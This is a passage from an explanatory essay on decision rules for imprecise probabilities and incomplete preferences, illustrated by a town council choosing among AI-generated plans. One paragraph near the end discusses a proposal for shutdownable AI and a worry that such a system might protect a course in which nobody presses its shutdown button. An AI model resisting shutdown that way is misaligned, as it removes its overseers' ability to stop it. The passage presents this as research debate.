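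*Maximality* avoids this by comparing two plans at the same probability each time. Write EU(X, *p*) for the expected utility of plan X when the probability of a severe winter is *p*:

discard X if, for some plan Y, EU(Y, *p*) > EU(X, *p*) at every *p* in the credal set

A plan that survives this rule is *maximal*, meaning that no single rival beats it over the whole range of *p*. The statistician Peter Walley is the rule's best-known advocate, and Levi traces the term to Amartya Sen's work on social choice. Among the council's plans, A beats C only when *p* is below 0.55, B beats C only when *p* is above 0.45, and A beats B only when *p* is below 0.5. A, B and C are therefore all maximal. D is not, because C beats it over the whole range.

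Levi (1974), in *On indeterminate probabilities*, proposed a stricter rule called *E-admissibility*, and Troffaes also cites I. J. Good for the idea:

keep X only if, at some *p* in the credal set, EU(X, *p*) ≥ EU(Y, *p*) for every plan Y

Maximality allows a different probability for each rival, whereas E-admissibility requires a single probability at which the plan is at least as good as all its rivals. Plan C beats B when *p* is 0.3 and beats A when *p* is 0.58, but it never beats both at once because the better of A and B is always worth at least 50, so only A and B are E-admissible.

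Applying this rule requires checking probabilities within the range as well as at its two ends. If C yielded 55 instead of 45 in either winter, A would still lead at 0.2 and B at 0.6, but C would be best between 0.45 and 0.55. C would be E-admissible, provided that the credal set includes those middle values. A council that trusted two forecasters, one at 0.2 and one at 0.6, and saw no reason to admit anything in between would have to rule C out.

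Troffaes shows that every E-admissible plan is also maximal once the dominated plans are removed, and that every maximal plan survives interval dominance. In his coin example, all six bets survive statewise dominance, five survive interval dominance, four are maximal and three are E-admissible. Under interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility, better evidence never brings back a discarded plan. If a new forecast narrowed the council's range to between 0.2 and 0.45, each of these rules would leave only plan A.

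### Rules that always pick a plan

A council that must sign a budget on Monday may not be satisfied with a shortlist. *Gamma-maximin* scores each plan by its lowest expected utility and takes the best score:

choose the X with the highest value of min EU(X, *p*) over the credal set

Gamma is a common symbol for the set of probabilities. C wins with 45, followed by A with 40, D with 34 and B with 20. The rule has appeared under several names, and Jansen and colleagues credit it to Kofler and Menges (1976) and Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989). When the chooser knows nothing about the probabilities, the rule reduces to Abraham Wald's older *maximin* rule, which picks the plan whose worst payoff is highest.

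*Gamma-maximax*, for which Troffaes cites Satia and Lave, is the optimistic counterpart:

choose the X with the highest value of max EU(X, *p*) over the credal set

It picks A, whose highest expected utility is 80. Utkin and Augustin consider the worst case alone too pessimistic and prefer a compromise, which they note Daniel Ellsberg had already suggested when he published his well-known experiments on ambiguity. The chooser sets a caution level between 0 and 1 and scores each plan as follows:

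score = caution × lowest expected utility + (1 − caution) × highest expected utility

Plan A scores 80 minus 40 times the caution level, and C always scores 45. The council would therefore prefer C only at a caution level above 0.875, which is nearly complete caution. This threshold doesn't determine what level the council should adopt.

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed *minimax regret* in 1951. The regret of a plan is the amount by which it falls short of the best plan available:

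regret(X, *p*) = the highest expected utility of any plan at *p* − EU(X, *p*)

choose the X whose largest regret over the credal set is smallest

When *p* is 0.2, A is the best plan, with 80, so C has a regret of 35, D of 42 and B of 60. When *p* is 0.6, B is the best plan, with 60, so A has a regret of 20, D of 26 and C of 15. Each plan's largest regret is always at one end of the range, so the council only needs to check these two values of *p*. A's largest regret is 20, compared with 35 for C, 42 for D and 60 for B, so the council picks A under this rule.

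Savage's original version compares payoffs in each possible future without using a range for *p*. On the council's table, it selects C instead of A, because C falls 55 short in both winters, while D falls up to 70 short and A and B each fall 100 short in one winter. Using the evidence that *p* lies between 0.2 and 0.6 changes the choice to A. The same three statisticians, Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin, later made a related criticism of Wald's maximin in *Concepts for Decision Making under Severe Uncertainty* (2018). They argue that applying it when some information about probabilities exists means deliberately ignoring that information.

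### Choosing a plan that is never best

Gamma-maximin picks C. This looks like an error, because at every value of *p* the council considers possible, some other plan has a higher expected utility.

Levi thinks choosing C is an error, and he uses a problem with the same structure to show why. Subtracting 45 from the payoffs of A, B and C gives his two bets, which each win 55 in one case and lose 45 in the other, and his option of not betting. He argues that just as nobody should accept a claim they have ruled out as impossible, nobody should choose an option that is not best under any probability they have left open. A strict Bayesian also rejects C, because if the council has one correct value of *p* and merely doesn't know it, C is not the best plan at that value.

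Walley's maximality permits C, and Levi objects that it does so by discarding information. He changes the bets so that each wins 45 or loses 55, which corresponds to raising C's payoff from 45 to 55. C, which represents not betting, is then the best option when the two cases are about equally likely. Maximality gives the same result in both problems because it compares options only in pairs, and neither option in any pair is better under every probability considered. E-admissibility permits C only in the changed problem.

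The dispute would disappear if the council could toss a coin between A and B. Before the toss, it would expect 50 in either a mild or a severe winter, compared with 45 from C. Gamma-maximin would then also recommend the toss. Walley shows that maximality and E-admissibility agree whenever the menu includes all such random mixtures, and he thinks this assumption is reasonable. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues found an exception for credal sets that exclude their boundary, as when *p* can be arbitrarily close to 0.2 but must exceed it. Levi replies that such menus are rare, and a town might well refuse to decide by coin toss whether to close its riverfront.

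If the council cannot toss a coin, it can reasonably defend choosing C. It knows that A or B is better than C, but not which. If it picks B and *p* turns out to be 0.2, its expected utility is 20, whereas C would have given it 45. Troffaes adds that the Gamma-maximin plan is the best the chooser can do if an opponent sets the probabilities to hurt the chooser, an assumption that fits a battle better than the weather. Gärdenfors and Sahlin recommend maximising the lowest expected utility as a general rule. They count it as an advantage that the rule ranks all the plans and gives consistent choices when the set of available plans changes.

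How convincing this is depends on how far C's guaranteed utility exceeds the worst cases of the other plans. Compared with A, plan C gains at most 5 points of expected utility and gives up as many as 35, so it is a poor choice unless the council cares almost only about the worst case. If the evidence allowed any value of *p* from 0.2 to 0.8, A and B could each fall to 20, and C's 45 would be much more attractive.

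Choosing the safe option every time can also produce a worse total over several decisions, as Walley warned. Suppose the council's town has two districts, one choosing between A and C and the other between B and C. Gamma-maximin picks C in each district, and if the results simply add, the town gets 90. With A in the first district and B in the second, it would get 100 in either kind of winter. Levi does not consider this a problem, because a chooser who expects both decisions should consider them together, and one who doesn't expect the second has nothing to worry about. That is fair for an individual, but in a large organization two departments may each ask a model for plans without knowing about the other.

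Levi allows, but does not require, caution as a second step after E-admissibility. For the council, this would mean first removing C and D, then choosing A over B because A's minimum is 40 and B's is 20.

### How an unchosen plan can change the choice

Now suppose that the model adds a fifth plan to the menu. Plan E is a more ambitious flood defence that pays 0 in a mild winter and 150 in a severe one. (A utility of 150 just means a result better than the old best.) Its expected utility is 150*p*, which is 30 when *p* is 0.2 and 90 when *p* is 0.6. A council that uses minimax regret has to recalculate:

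| Plan | Largest regret without E | Largest regret with E |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 50 |
| B | 60 | 60 |
| C | 35 | 45 |
| D | 42 | 56 |
| E | not on the menu | 50 |

Adding E moves the choice from A to C, even though E itself is not chosen and A and C are unchanged. E raises the value of the best plan at the upper end of the range from 60 to 90, so A now falls 50 short of the best there and C falls 45 short. Before E was added, C's largest shortfall was at the lower end of the range, where it was well behind A. E does not change that shortfall.

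The statistician Herman Chernoff criticised minimax regret on these grounds in 1954. It is odd to prefer A to C and then switch on hearing about a plan one does not want. The switch also means that whoever lists the plans, including a model, can influence the choice by adding a plan that is not adopted. This need not be intentional. If a second run of the model happened to leave out plan E, the council would choose A instead of C.

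One reply from supporters of regret comes from the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, who published a theory of choice based on regret in 1982. They argued that it is not irrational for people who expect to feel regret to take it into account. What they would regret depends on what they turned down, so the menu ought to matter. This argument works better for the version of the rule that compares payoffs in each future than for the version that compares expected utilities at each probability. The council will find out whether the winter was severe, but it will probably never learn whether the right probability was 0.2 or 0.6, so nobody will feel regret over a shortfall in expected utility calculated at one of those values.

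Charles Manski, an economist who has long recommended minimax regret for public policy, defends it differently. He thinks the rule should be judged by how well choosers do with the options they actually have, rather than by what they would have chosen from another menu. Another reply is that the council learns something from E. If the town really could get 150 out of a severe winter, A was always a worse response to severe winters than the original menu suggested.

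Both of these replies assume that the table's figures for E are correct. If E's true payoff in a severe winter were 120, the correct regrets would be 32 for A and 35 for C, and the council should have stayed with A. Any stated payoff between 125 and about 156 changes the choice to C, and a higher one changes it to E. A 30-point error in the payoff of a plan the council never adopts can therefore change which plan it does adopt. The error may well go unnoticed, because people tend to check the plan they are about to carry out rather than the ones they rejected. A council that uses minimax regret should recalculate with each rejected plan left out in turn. If leaving one out changes the answer, the council should check that plan's figures as carefully as the winner's.

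Gamma-maximin has no such problem, because each plan's score depends only on that plan. When E is added with a score of 30, C still ranks first with 45 and A still has 40. Maximality is almost as stable, since a new plan can rule out an existing one only by beating it at every admitted probability, as E does to B.

E-admissibility is less stable than maximality. With only A and C on the menu, both are E-admissible, but adding B removes C. Combined with the cautious second step, this can produce a reversal much like the one under minimax regret. Given only A and C, the council would choose C for its higher floor. With B added, it would choose A, although it doesn't want B. Levi accepts such reversals. He argues that they would be a sign of irrationality only if the chooser had a complete ranking, and there isn't one when the probability is unsettled. His argument gives regret theorists some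 support, because requiring consistency across menus comes close to requiring a complete ranking, which the evidence doesn't supply. It doesn't protect the council against a badly estimated plan E.

### When values are uncertain as well

Every rule so far requires exact payoffs. The council had to value C's result at 45, which is hard for people who could not agree on a safety weight for a bridge. Jansen and colleagues offer a method for choosers who only partly know both their own values and the probabilities.

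The chooser lists which results are at least as good as which others, and separately lists which improvements are at least as large as which others. For example, the second list might include the judgment that going from result *a* to result *b* is worth more than going from *c* to *d*. Either list may have gaps. The method then uses every assignment of utilities that fits both lists, together with every probability in the credal set. In its most permissive form, it keeps a plan if the plan is best under at least one combination of these utilities and probabilities.

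The council might be able to rank the outcomes of the original four plans but not put a number on C's result. Suppose the good outcomes of A and B are equally good and the best of all, their bad outcomes are equally bad and the worst, C's result lies somewhere in between, and D's results are worse than C's. C's utility could then be anywhere between 0 and 100. If it is 70 and *p* is 0.5, C beats both A and B, so the council keeps all three and rules out only D.

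Suppose the council adds one judgement to the second list, that going from the worst result to C's is a smaller improvement than going from C's to the best. This puts C below 50. One of A and B is always worth at least 50, so C can't be best at any value of *p*. Dropping C leaves the same shortlist as E-admissibility did, and no one has to defend the figure of 45.

Jansen and colleagues illustrate some stricter versions with a woman who has three job offers. The salary and benefits of each job depend on which of four economic scenarios occurs. She can rank the scenarios from most to least likely but does not give them numerical probabilities. She ranks one package above another only if it pays at least as much and includes every benefit of the other.

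One version requires a plan to be the best at every admitted probability under at least one fitting assignment of utilities. Only the first job passes. In the most likely scenario, it pays 5,000 a month and comes with all five benefits she cares about, which beats the other two offers however she values them. Her ranking of the scenarios allows this scenario to have probability 1, and at that extreme neither of the other jobs can be best. The result can depend heavily on whether the credal set includes such an extreme. If she ruled it out, the other two jobs might pass as well.

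In the most demanding version, she prefers one job to another only if it is at least as good under all the admitted utilities and probabilities. By that standard, she cannot rank any of the three jobs above another.

A third approach calculates a range of expected utility for each job and then applies a worst-case rule, a best-case rule or a mixture of the two. With utilities on a scale from 0 to 1, the first job's range runs from 0.25 to 1 and the other two run from 0 to 1. These ranges are too wide to be of much use. To narrow them, Jansen and colleagues add a *granularity*, the smallest difference in utility that the chooser would notice. At a granularity of 0.03, the first job runs from about 0.42 to 1, the second from 0.32 to 0.7 and the third from 0.22 to 0.7, so the first job is best under both the worst-case and the best-case rule.

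People rarely know their own granularity, the smallest difference that matters to them. Jansen and colleagues therefore suggest raising the assumed value gradually until the chosen rule separates two options, and then asking the chooser whether differences smaller than that value don't matter to them. If they do, the two options stay unranked.

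## Choosing when several plans remain

Maximality leaves the council with plans A, B and C for the winter, and the range of reasonable safety weights leaves P and Q unranked for the bridge. The council still has to adopt one plan for each. The simplest view is that it may adopt any plan that has not lost to another. Bradley, in *Pick the sugar*, calls this principle "maximality is sufficient for permission":

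if the chooser strictly prefers no other available plan to X, the chooser may pick X

A stricter test would require a plan to be at least as good as every rival. P and Q both fail that test, so a council that insisted on it would leave its bridge unrepaired. Bales, Cohen and Handfield note in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* that Amartya Sen made the same point about ethics, where it can be possible to bring about a result that is no worse than any alternative even when no result is at least as good as all the others. As long as the chooser's preferences don't run in a circle, a finite set of plans always contains at least one that passes the weaker test.

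Levi would object that the principle permits plan C, which is never the best, and Chang would object that it lets a council toss a coin between plans on a par. Under either objection, the council still has a choice it can defend. The principle causes more trouble when the chooser cannot see what the plans contain, or when one choice follows another.

### Two boxes and a dollar

The philosopher Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, set a puzzle known as *opaque sweetening*. It goes like this, with holidays as the prizes:

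1. Someone has no preference between a ski holiday and a beach holiday, and adding a dollar to either one does not give them a preference.
2. A coin toss decides which of two closed boxes gets the ski voucher and which gets the beach voucher. The chooser does not see how the coin lands.
3. The host puts a dollar in the right-hand box while the chooser watches.
4. The chooser takes one box home.

| Box | Heads | Tails |
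|---|---|---|
| Right | Beach + $1 | Ski + $1 |
| Left | Ski | Beach |

The chooser may obviously take the right-hand box. The puzzle is whether they must.

One argument that the chooser must take the right-hand box is based on the boxes' *prospects*. An option's prospect is the list of its possible outcomes with their probabilities. The left box offers an even chance of either holiday, and the right box offers the same chances plus a dollar. Hare compares this with a one-box game, in which the box holds one of the two holidays and the chooser can take it with or without an extra dollar. Refusing the dollar in that game would be irrational. The prospects are the same in both games, so if only prospects matter, leaving the right-hand box is irrational too.

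The opposing argument takes each result of the coin toss separately. The choice is between the beach plus a dollar and skiing if the coin landed heads, or between skiing plus a dollar and the beach if it landed tails, and the chooser has no preference in either case. They therefore know in advance that looking inside both boxes would leave them without a preference, and it seems odd to require them to have one merely because the boxes are shut. Hare calls the theory built on this thought *deferentialism*, because it lets people defer to their better-informed selves. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of his later book, *The Limits of Kindness*, describes a weightier case, in which a rescuer can save one person in three hours or a different person in two and a half. If the rescuer would have no preference on learning who was who, deferentialism lets them have none beforehand.

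Hare leans towards the argument from prospects and develops it into a theory called *prospectism*. A *coherent completion* of someone's preferences fills every gap in them without reversing any preference they already have. Prospectism allows an option only if it has the highest expected utility under at least one coherent completion. For the bridge, each safety weight from 0.4 to 0.7 gives one completion, so prospectism treats unsettled values much as E-admissibility treats unsettled probabilities. Every completion ranks each holiday with a dollar above the same holiday without one, so the right-hand box has the higher expected utility under every completion.

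### Plans the council cannot open

The puzzle applies to someone who must buy a plan without being able to read it first. Suppose two firms, North and South, have each used an AI model to plan the bridge repair, and neither will show its plan until the council signs. The council knows that one firm has P and the other has Q, and that North is equally likely to have either. North also promises better guard rails, which would add half a point of safety to either plan. North's plan is therefore either P+ (8.5 for safety and 3 for speed) or Q+ (4.5 for safety and 8 for speed).

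With a safety weight of *w*, the average scores are:

North: ½(3 + 5.5*w*) + ½(8 − 3.5*w*) = 5.5 + *w*

South: ½(3 + 5*w*) + ½(8 − 4*w*) = 5.5 + 0.5*w*

North is ahead at every weight, by 5.9 to 5.7 at 0.4 and by 6.2 to 5.85 at 0.7. But if the council could open both plans, it would find either P+ and Q or Q+ and P. It could not rank either pair, because the order reverses within its range of weights, at about 0.53 for the first pair and about 0.59 for the second.

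A chooser without the model's rationale is often in this position, able to see a small advantage, such as a lower fee or a better warranty, but not the large trade-off. The argument from prospects requires the council to sign with North, and the other argument allows but does not require it, so North is the safer choice while philosophers disagree.

This depends on the even odds, and the odds may not be even, because a firm might add guard rails when its plan scores badly on safety. If the council thinks there is a five-in-six chance that North holds the fast plan, North leads by about 6.4 to 5.2 at a weight of 0.4, but South leads by about 6.3 to 5.8 at 0.7. Prospectism then allows the council to choose either firm.

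Bales and colleagues make the same change to Hare's boxes by replacing the coin with a die, and they count the result against prospectism. In the one-box game, the chooser should take the dollar whatever the odds, so they suspect that the intuition behind that game has little to do with prospects. They may be right about that, but prospectism's answer to the changed case seems reasonable. With unequal odds, the council is choosing between a plan that is probably fast and one that is probably safe, and half a point of safety need not decide the choice.

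### The competitiveness criterion

Bales and colleagues use a general criterion to defend the freedom to take either box. They call an option *competitive* if, in every state of the world, its outcome is no worse than that of any alternative. Under their criterion, *Competitiveness*, a chooser may always take a competitive option. Both of Hare's boxes are competitive, so if the criterion is correct, prospectism is false.

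The criterion applies only when the choice does not affect how likely each state is. Otherwise, a fatalist could use it to justify ignoring an air-raid siren, reasoning that they will either die or survive and would rather skip the shelter in both cases. The criterion also helps only where the outcomes themselves are hard to compare, so it cannot settle the winter budget. A does worse than B in a severe winter, B does worse than A in a mild one, and C and D do worse than A or B in both, so none of the four plans is competitive.

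Hare has another argument for the right-hand box. The dollar is a reason to take it, and the chooser knows of no reason to take the left one. Bales and colleagues reply with a story about someone who has lost everything in a fire. A charity hides vouchers for a suit shop and a casual-clothes shop in two boxes, again by coin toss, and adds a dollar to the right-hand box. If the coin landed heads, it also adds a suit to each box:

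| Box | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Suit voucher + suit + $1 | Casual voucher + $1 |
| Left | Casual voucher + suit | Suit voucher |

The person would far rather have casual clothes and one good suit than anything else on offer, and only the left-hand box can provide that. But each box has the same chance of containing each voucher and the suit, and the right-hand box has a dollar more, so counting reasons item by item leads to the wrong box. The example shows that the items must be valued in combination, but this doesn't justify choosing the left-hand box in Hare's puzzle, where the combinations also have equal chances.

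*Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* (Doody 2019) examines whether Competitiveness is supported by its similarity to the less controversial rule that a chooser may take an option that is at least as good as every rival in every state. Two options that both meet that standard are equally good in every state, so it can't matter which one the chooser takes. But two options that are merely no worse than each other may be as different as P and Q, so the same reasoning doesn't support Competitiveness.

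Doody objects that prospectism sometimes requires an option that can never turn out better than a rival and may turn out worse. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that both firms hold the safe plan and that South's is the improved version, with the remaining 90 percent split evenly between the original two possibilities. South is now never worse than North and might be better, but North's average is still higher by 0.4*w, so prospectism requires the council to sign with North. Doody thinks the council is at least permitted to choose South. Bales and colleagues also state a stronger criterion, under which a chooser must take a competitive option if only some of the options are competitive. Here it would require South, so the council cannot satisfy both that criterion and prospectism.

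### The case for looking only at chances

*Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (Bader 2017) and *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson 2025) defend taking the dollar. Both rely on *stochastic dominance*, the principle that people should prefer one gamble to another if it gives them the same chances of outcomes they like better. Suppose one gamble pays $4 on heads and $2 on tails, and another pays $1 on heads and $3 on tails. The first is better, even though the second pays more on tails, because it gives an even chance of $4 or $2 rather than $3 or $1.

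Francis and Gustafsson also doubt that it is always permissible to share the attitudes of one's better-informed self. Someone might have to choose between two bets on a fair coin. One pays a better prize on heads and a lesser prize on tails, and the other pays the same prizes the other way round. They know they would prefer one of the bets if they could see how the coin landed, but they should still be indifferent now. If deferring to the informed self is a mistake here, defenders of deference need to explain why it works when the informed self has no preference.

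Their positive argument runs as follows:

1. Someone is about to get either an apple or poison, depending on a fair coin. They shouldn't care whether the apple comes with heads or with tails. The same is true of an orange and poison.
2. When two gambles give the same result in some state, the chooser can ignore that state in comparing them. This is the *sure-thing principle*.
3. From these two steps and the transitivity of preference, it follows that the person shouldn't care whether heads brings the apple and tails the orange or the other way round, even if they can't compare the fruits.
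4. In the same way, a box with skiing on heads and the beach on tails is as good as a box with the beach on heads and skiing on tails.
5. The right-hand box is better than that second box in both states, because it holds the same holidays plus a dollar. So it is also better than the left box.

A defender of Competitiveness has to reject one of these steps, and each is hard to reject. Step 1 concerns only outcomes that everyone can rank, so doubts about incomparable goods are no reason to reject it.

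Accepting step 2 may mean rejecting another plausible principle, Negative Dominance, which says that nobody should prefer one gamble to another unless they prefer some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, shows that this principle conflicts with Independence, a close relative of the sure-thing principle, when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough set of options. Preferring the right-hand box is compatible with Negative Dominance, because skiing plus a dollar is better than skiing alone. But principles like the one in step 2 may conflict with it in other cases, and Francis and Gustafsson do reject it. Their example is a choice between a job with a salary of $160,000 and 35 days' holiday, and a coin toss between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. The toss averages $150,000 and 30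 days. The fixed offer beats both averages, so someone could sensibly prefer it to the toss even if they can't rank it against either package in the toss. The example is persuasive for people who value every extra dollar the same and every extra day the same, however many they already have, though few people value days off that way when they have only five.

### Letting every ranking vote

Prospectism can still leave several options. Offered P, P+ and Q in plain sight, it rules out P, because P+ is better on every completion, but allows the other two. *Ensemble prospectism* narrows the choice by treating each completion's ranking as a vote. Three strict rankings of these plans keep P+ above P:

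| Ranking | First (2 points) | Second (1 point) | Third (0 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P+ | Q | P |
| 2 | Q | P+ | P |
| 3 | P+ | P | Q |

Under this scoring system, known as the Borda count, P+ gets 5 points, Q gets 3 and P gets 1. The council should therefore choose P+.

The argument for the method comes from a guessing game that the statistician David Blackwell introduced in 1951. Two slips of paper each have a different number on them. The player sees one slip, picked at random, and must guess whether its number is the larger. Thomas Cover found a way to do better than chance. The player draws a random threshold from a distribution that covers the whole number line, guesses that the number they saw is larger if it is above the threshold, and otherwise guesses that the other number is. The player is always right if the threshold falls between the two numbers, and right half the time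 otherwise. So if there is a 10 percent chance that the threshold falls between them, the player wins 55 percent of the time.

A council with time to study only one of two plans could use this method directly. It would pick which plan to study by coin toss, put a value on it, and keep it only if that value was above a random threshold. The advantage over choosing by coin toss alone might be tiny, because it depends on how likely the threshold is to fall between the two plans' values.

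Ensemble prospectism uses P as the threshold. If Q's unknown value is below P's, P+ is certainly better than Q. If it is above P's, the argument gives P+ and Q equal chances of being better. Overall, P+ has better-than-even odds. But the argument assumes the equal chances, and it also assumes that Q has a definite value the council doesn't know. The second assumption makes sense if the council doesn't know the right safety weight. If the plans are on a par, however, neither is better, so there are no odds of picking the better one.

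The result of the vote also depends on which other plans are on the list. P+ beats Q only because the list contains a worse version of P+ and no worse version of Q. If the model added two inferior versions of Q, ten strict rankings would be possible, and Q would come first in six of them. Near-duplicates are common in AI-generated lists, so the council should remove them before holding such a vote. In this example, removing P and the inferior versions of Q produces a tie between P+ and Q, so the vote doesn't settle the council's choice.

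### Losing by a series of permitted steps

Repeated choices create a different problem. Suppose the council has adopted P+ and the model then proposes Q. The council has no preference between them, so it may switch. A month later the model proposes P, and the council may switch again. If it switches both times, it ends up with its original repair but half a point less safety. If a contractor then offers to restore the half-point for a small fee, the council has good reason to pay, and the cycle can begin again.

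Philosophers call a series of trades like this a *money pump*. Peterson (2015), in *Prospectism and the weak money pump argument*, used it to argue against prospectism, which allows every step because Q beats P+ at a safety weight of 0.4 and P beats Q at 0.7. The pump is called weak because the council is free to refuse the swaps, but a theory of rational choice arguably shouldn't even allow a foreseeable loss. Ensemble prospectism would avoid the loss if the council held one vote over all three plans and kept to the result.

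Refusing every swap that isn't a clear improvement would also stop the pump. A commenter on *Why Not Subagents*, a post by John Wentworth and David Lorell, calls this a myopic veto rule and points out that it also causes losses. Suppose the council starts with P and can reach P+, a better plan, only by first switching to Q. At a weight of 0.7, Q scores lower than P, so the rule blocks the first swap and the council never reaches P+.

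Bradley's version of the problem shows why he rejects the principle that every maximal option is permissible. Someone has two boxes, one holding a safari and the other a scuba holiday, and can't compare the two holidays. On Monday, they put $50 in one of the boxes, and on Tuesday, they choose which box to take. Suppose they put the money with the safari and then take the scuba holiday. The principle permits this because they don't prefer the safari with $50 to scuba without it, even though they could have had scuba and the $50.

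Bradley thinks that preferences can be incomplete and that leaving the money behind is irrational, so he rejects the principle. He proposes that when people's preferences don't settle a choice, they should pick in a way that fits their earlier choices. Someone who puts the money with the safari implicitly commits to taking the safari. The philosopher Adam Elga objects to approaches of this type because Tuesday's choice is between the same two boxes however the money got there, so Monday's choice should make no difference. Bradley answers that honouring the commitment doesn't require acting against any preference. The person has to pick a box somehow, and a policy of picking consistently prevents losses. This is a good answer for the council, which would otherwise be choosing arbitrarily.

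### Dynamic Strong Maximality

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), an online post with mathematical proofs, turns a similar idea into a rule called *Dynamic Strong Maximality*. The chooser compares whole courses of action, including all the later steps, and proceeds in this order:

1. Discard any course that is worse than another available one.
2. Discard any course that is exactly as good as a discarded one, and repeat until nothing more drops out.
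3. Discard any remaining course that was worse than another at an earlier point in the sequence.
4. Pick any course that is left.

At first, the council can end up with P+, Q or P. P is worse than P+, so the council may keep P+ or switch to Q and stay there. Once it has switched, either Q or P would seem acceptable if the council considered only those two. The third step rules out P, because P was worse than P+ when the council could still have kept P+. In the version of the problem that defeats the veto rule, the council may move from P to Q and may go on to P+, but it can't remain at P.

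The post proves that a chooser who follows this rule and foresees the possible sequences, including those with chance events, never ends up with something worse than another result it could have reached. A broader version of the rule covers new options the chooser hadn't foreseen. It forbids picking anything worse than an option the chooser knowingly passed up. To follow it, the council would need to keep a record of the plans it has turned down. Otherwise, a newly elected council or a fresh run of the model that knew nothing of P+ could switch from Q to P without detecting the loss.

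Wentworth objected in a comment on the post that such a chooser acts as if its preferences had become complete. It settles on one acceptable course at the start, then behaves as if it had always ranked that course first. The post's term for this loss of open choices is *trammelling*, and Wentworth thought the rule had just moved all of it to the start.

The reply in the comments is that picking an option doesn't show a preference for it. A chooser who takes Q from a menu of P, P+ and Q might take P+ from the same menu next time. The post compares this to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule starts towards the hay, its destination is predictable, but it still doesn't prefer hay. For unforeseen options, the post accepts that some trammelling occurs but proves a limit. If the options fall into groups that can be ranked internally but not against one another,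 at least one option from each group stays open. In the bridge example, the rule can close off P, but it can't close off both P+ and Q.

How much the objection matters depends on why someone wants incomplete preferences. The post was a response to the philosopher Elliott Thornley's proposal for AI systems that let people shut them down. The proposal relies on the system having no preference between outcomes that differ in when the shutdown happens. Wentworth worried that a system that had settled on a course where nobody presses the button would then protect that course. The reply was that Thornley's other conditions should prevent this, but the post did not prove that they do when combined with its rule. The council has much less to worry about, because acting as if it preferred Q until the bridge is finished is part of carrying out a plan, and it can still choose a safer, slower repair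 for the next bridge.

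## Why the top-scored plan tends to disappoint

When several plans survive every rule, the council could adopt the one the model scored highest. So far it has worked from its own payoffs and ignored the model's scores. Those scores may contain information even though the council can't see the reasoning behind them. But the highest score on a menu tends to be too high, even when the scores are right on average.

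Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They treat a plan's *true value* as the figure an analyst would reach with unlimited time, money and computing power. A real analysis has far less of these, so its estimate has some error. The estimate is *unbiased* if its errors average to zero.

### How choosing the top score inflates it

Suppose two plans are equally good, and each score is equally likely to be one point too high or one point too low. If the errors are independent, both scores are too low only a quarter of the time. Otherwise, at least one is too high, and the chooser picks a plan with an inflated score. The chosen plan's score is therefore half a point too high on average, although neither plan's score is biased.

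Smith and Winkler start with three plans whose true value is exactly zero. Each score is a random draw from a bell-shaped normal distribution centred on zero, with a *standard deviation* (roughly, the size of a typical error) of one. The highest of the three scores averages 0.85, so the chooser expects 0.85 and gets nothing. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, derives the general formula for *n* plans:

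average top score = ∫ *v* × *n* × F(*v*)^(*n* − 1) × f(*v*) d*v*

Here F(*v*) is the probability that a single score falls below *v*, and f(*v*) is the density of scores at *v*. All *n* scores fall below *v* with probability F(*v*)^*n*, and the formula follows from that. The original paper's figures stop at ten plans, but the formula extends them:

| Number of equally good plans | Average top score |
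|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 300 | 2.88 |

The last row matches the longest menus in DASH-2. Most of the inflation already appears with ten plans, so randomly cutting a list of 300 to 100 does little to reduce it.

The plans don't have to be equally good. Call the top-scored plan X and the truly best plan Y, which may be the same plan. The argument runs as follows:

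1. X's score is at least as high as Y's, because X has the top score.
2. X's true value is no higher than Y's, because Y is the best plan.
3. So X's score exceeds X's true value by at least as much as Y's score exceeds Y's true value.
4. Y is the same plan however the errors fall, so the error in its score averages zero. The error in X's score therefore averages zero or more.

The average error is above zero whenever the chooser might pick the wrong plan. It shrinks as the plans differ more in true value, because the best one then wins more often on merit. The 2006 paper gave an average error of only 0.22 for three plans worth −1, 0 and 1. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) raised that figure to 0.54 after a consultant pointed out a simulation error. The original figure of 0.85 for equal plans was correct. Ben-Haim's notes, written twelve years after the correction,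 still reprint the old figures.

The top score is less inflated when the plans' scores share the same errors. If both scores in the two-plan example are always wrong in the same direction, the top score is too high half the time and too low half the time, so it is right on average. Plans for developing an oil field, for example, might all depend on the same estimate of how much oil it holds, so an error in that estimate would move all their scores together. Plans from a single AI model probably share many assumptions too. That makes the top score a fairer guide to which plan is better, but it doesn't protect the council if a shared assumption is wrong.

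The council's own payoffs are also estimates, and the same problem affects any rule that picks the plan with the highest figure. Under Gamma-maximin, for example, a plan can win because someone was too optimistic about its worst case.

A disappointing plan can still be the best choice available. In a 2026 blog post, *The optimizer's curse*, the statistician Andrew Gelman writes that the curse makes the estimate too optimistic but does not mean the chooser is deciding badly. Suppose true values vary from plan to plan with a standard deviation of one, and scoring errors have the same spread. With ten plans, the top score averages 2.2, and the plan behind it is worth 1.1 on average. With a hundred plans, those averages rise to 3.5 and 1.8. The disappointment grows from 1.1 to about 1.8, but the council also gets a better plan on average.

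### Shrinking the scores

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each score with a *prior*, meaning what the chooser would expect of such a plan before seeing its score. If the prior and the errors both follow normal distributions, the calculation is short. (A *variance* is a standard deviation squared.)

shrinkage factor = prior variance ÷ (prior variance + error variance)

corrected score = prior mean + shrinkage factor × (score − prior mean)

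The factor lies between 0 and 1. A precise score has a factor near 1 and barely changes, while a very noisy one moves almost all the way to the prior mean. If the prior and the error sizes are right, someone who picks the plan with the highest corrected score will not be disappointed on average.

When every plan has the same prior and equally reliable scores, the shrinkage factor is the same for all of them. Every above-average score falls but the ranking doesn't change, so the council would pick the same plan and expect less from it. Shrinkage changes the choice only when the plans differ in their priors or in how reliable their scores are.

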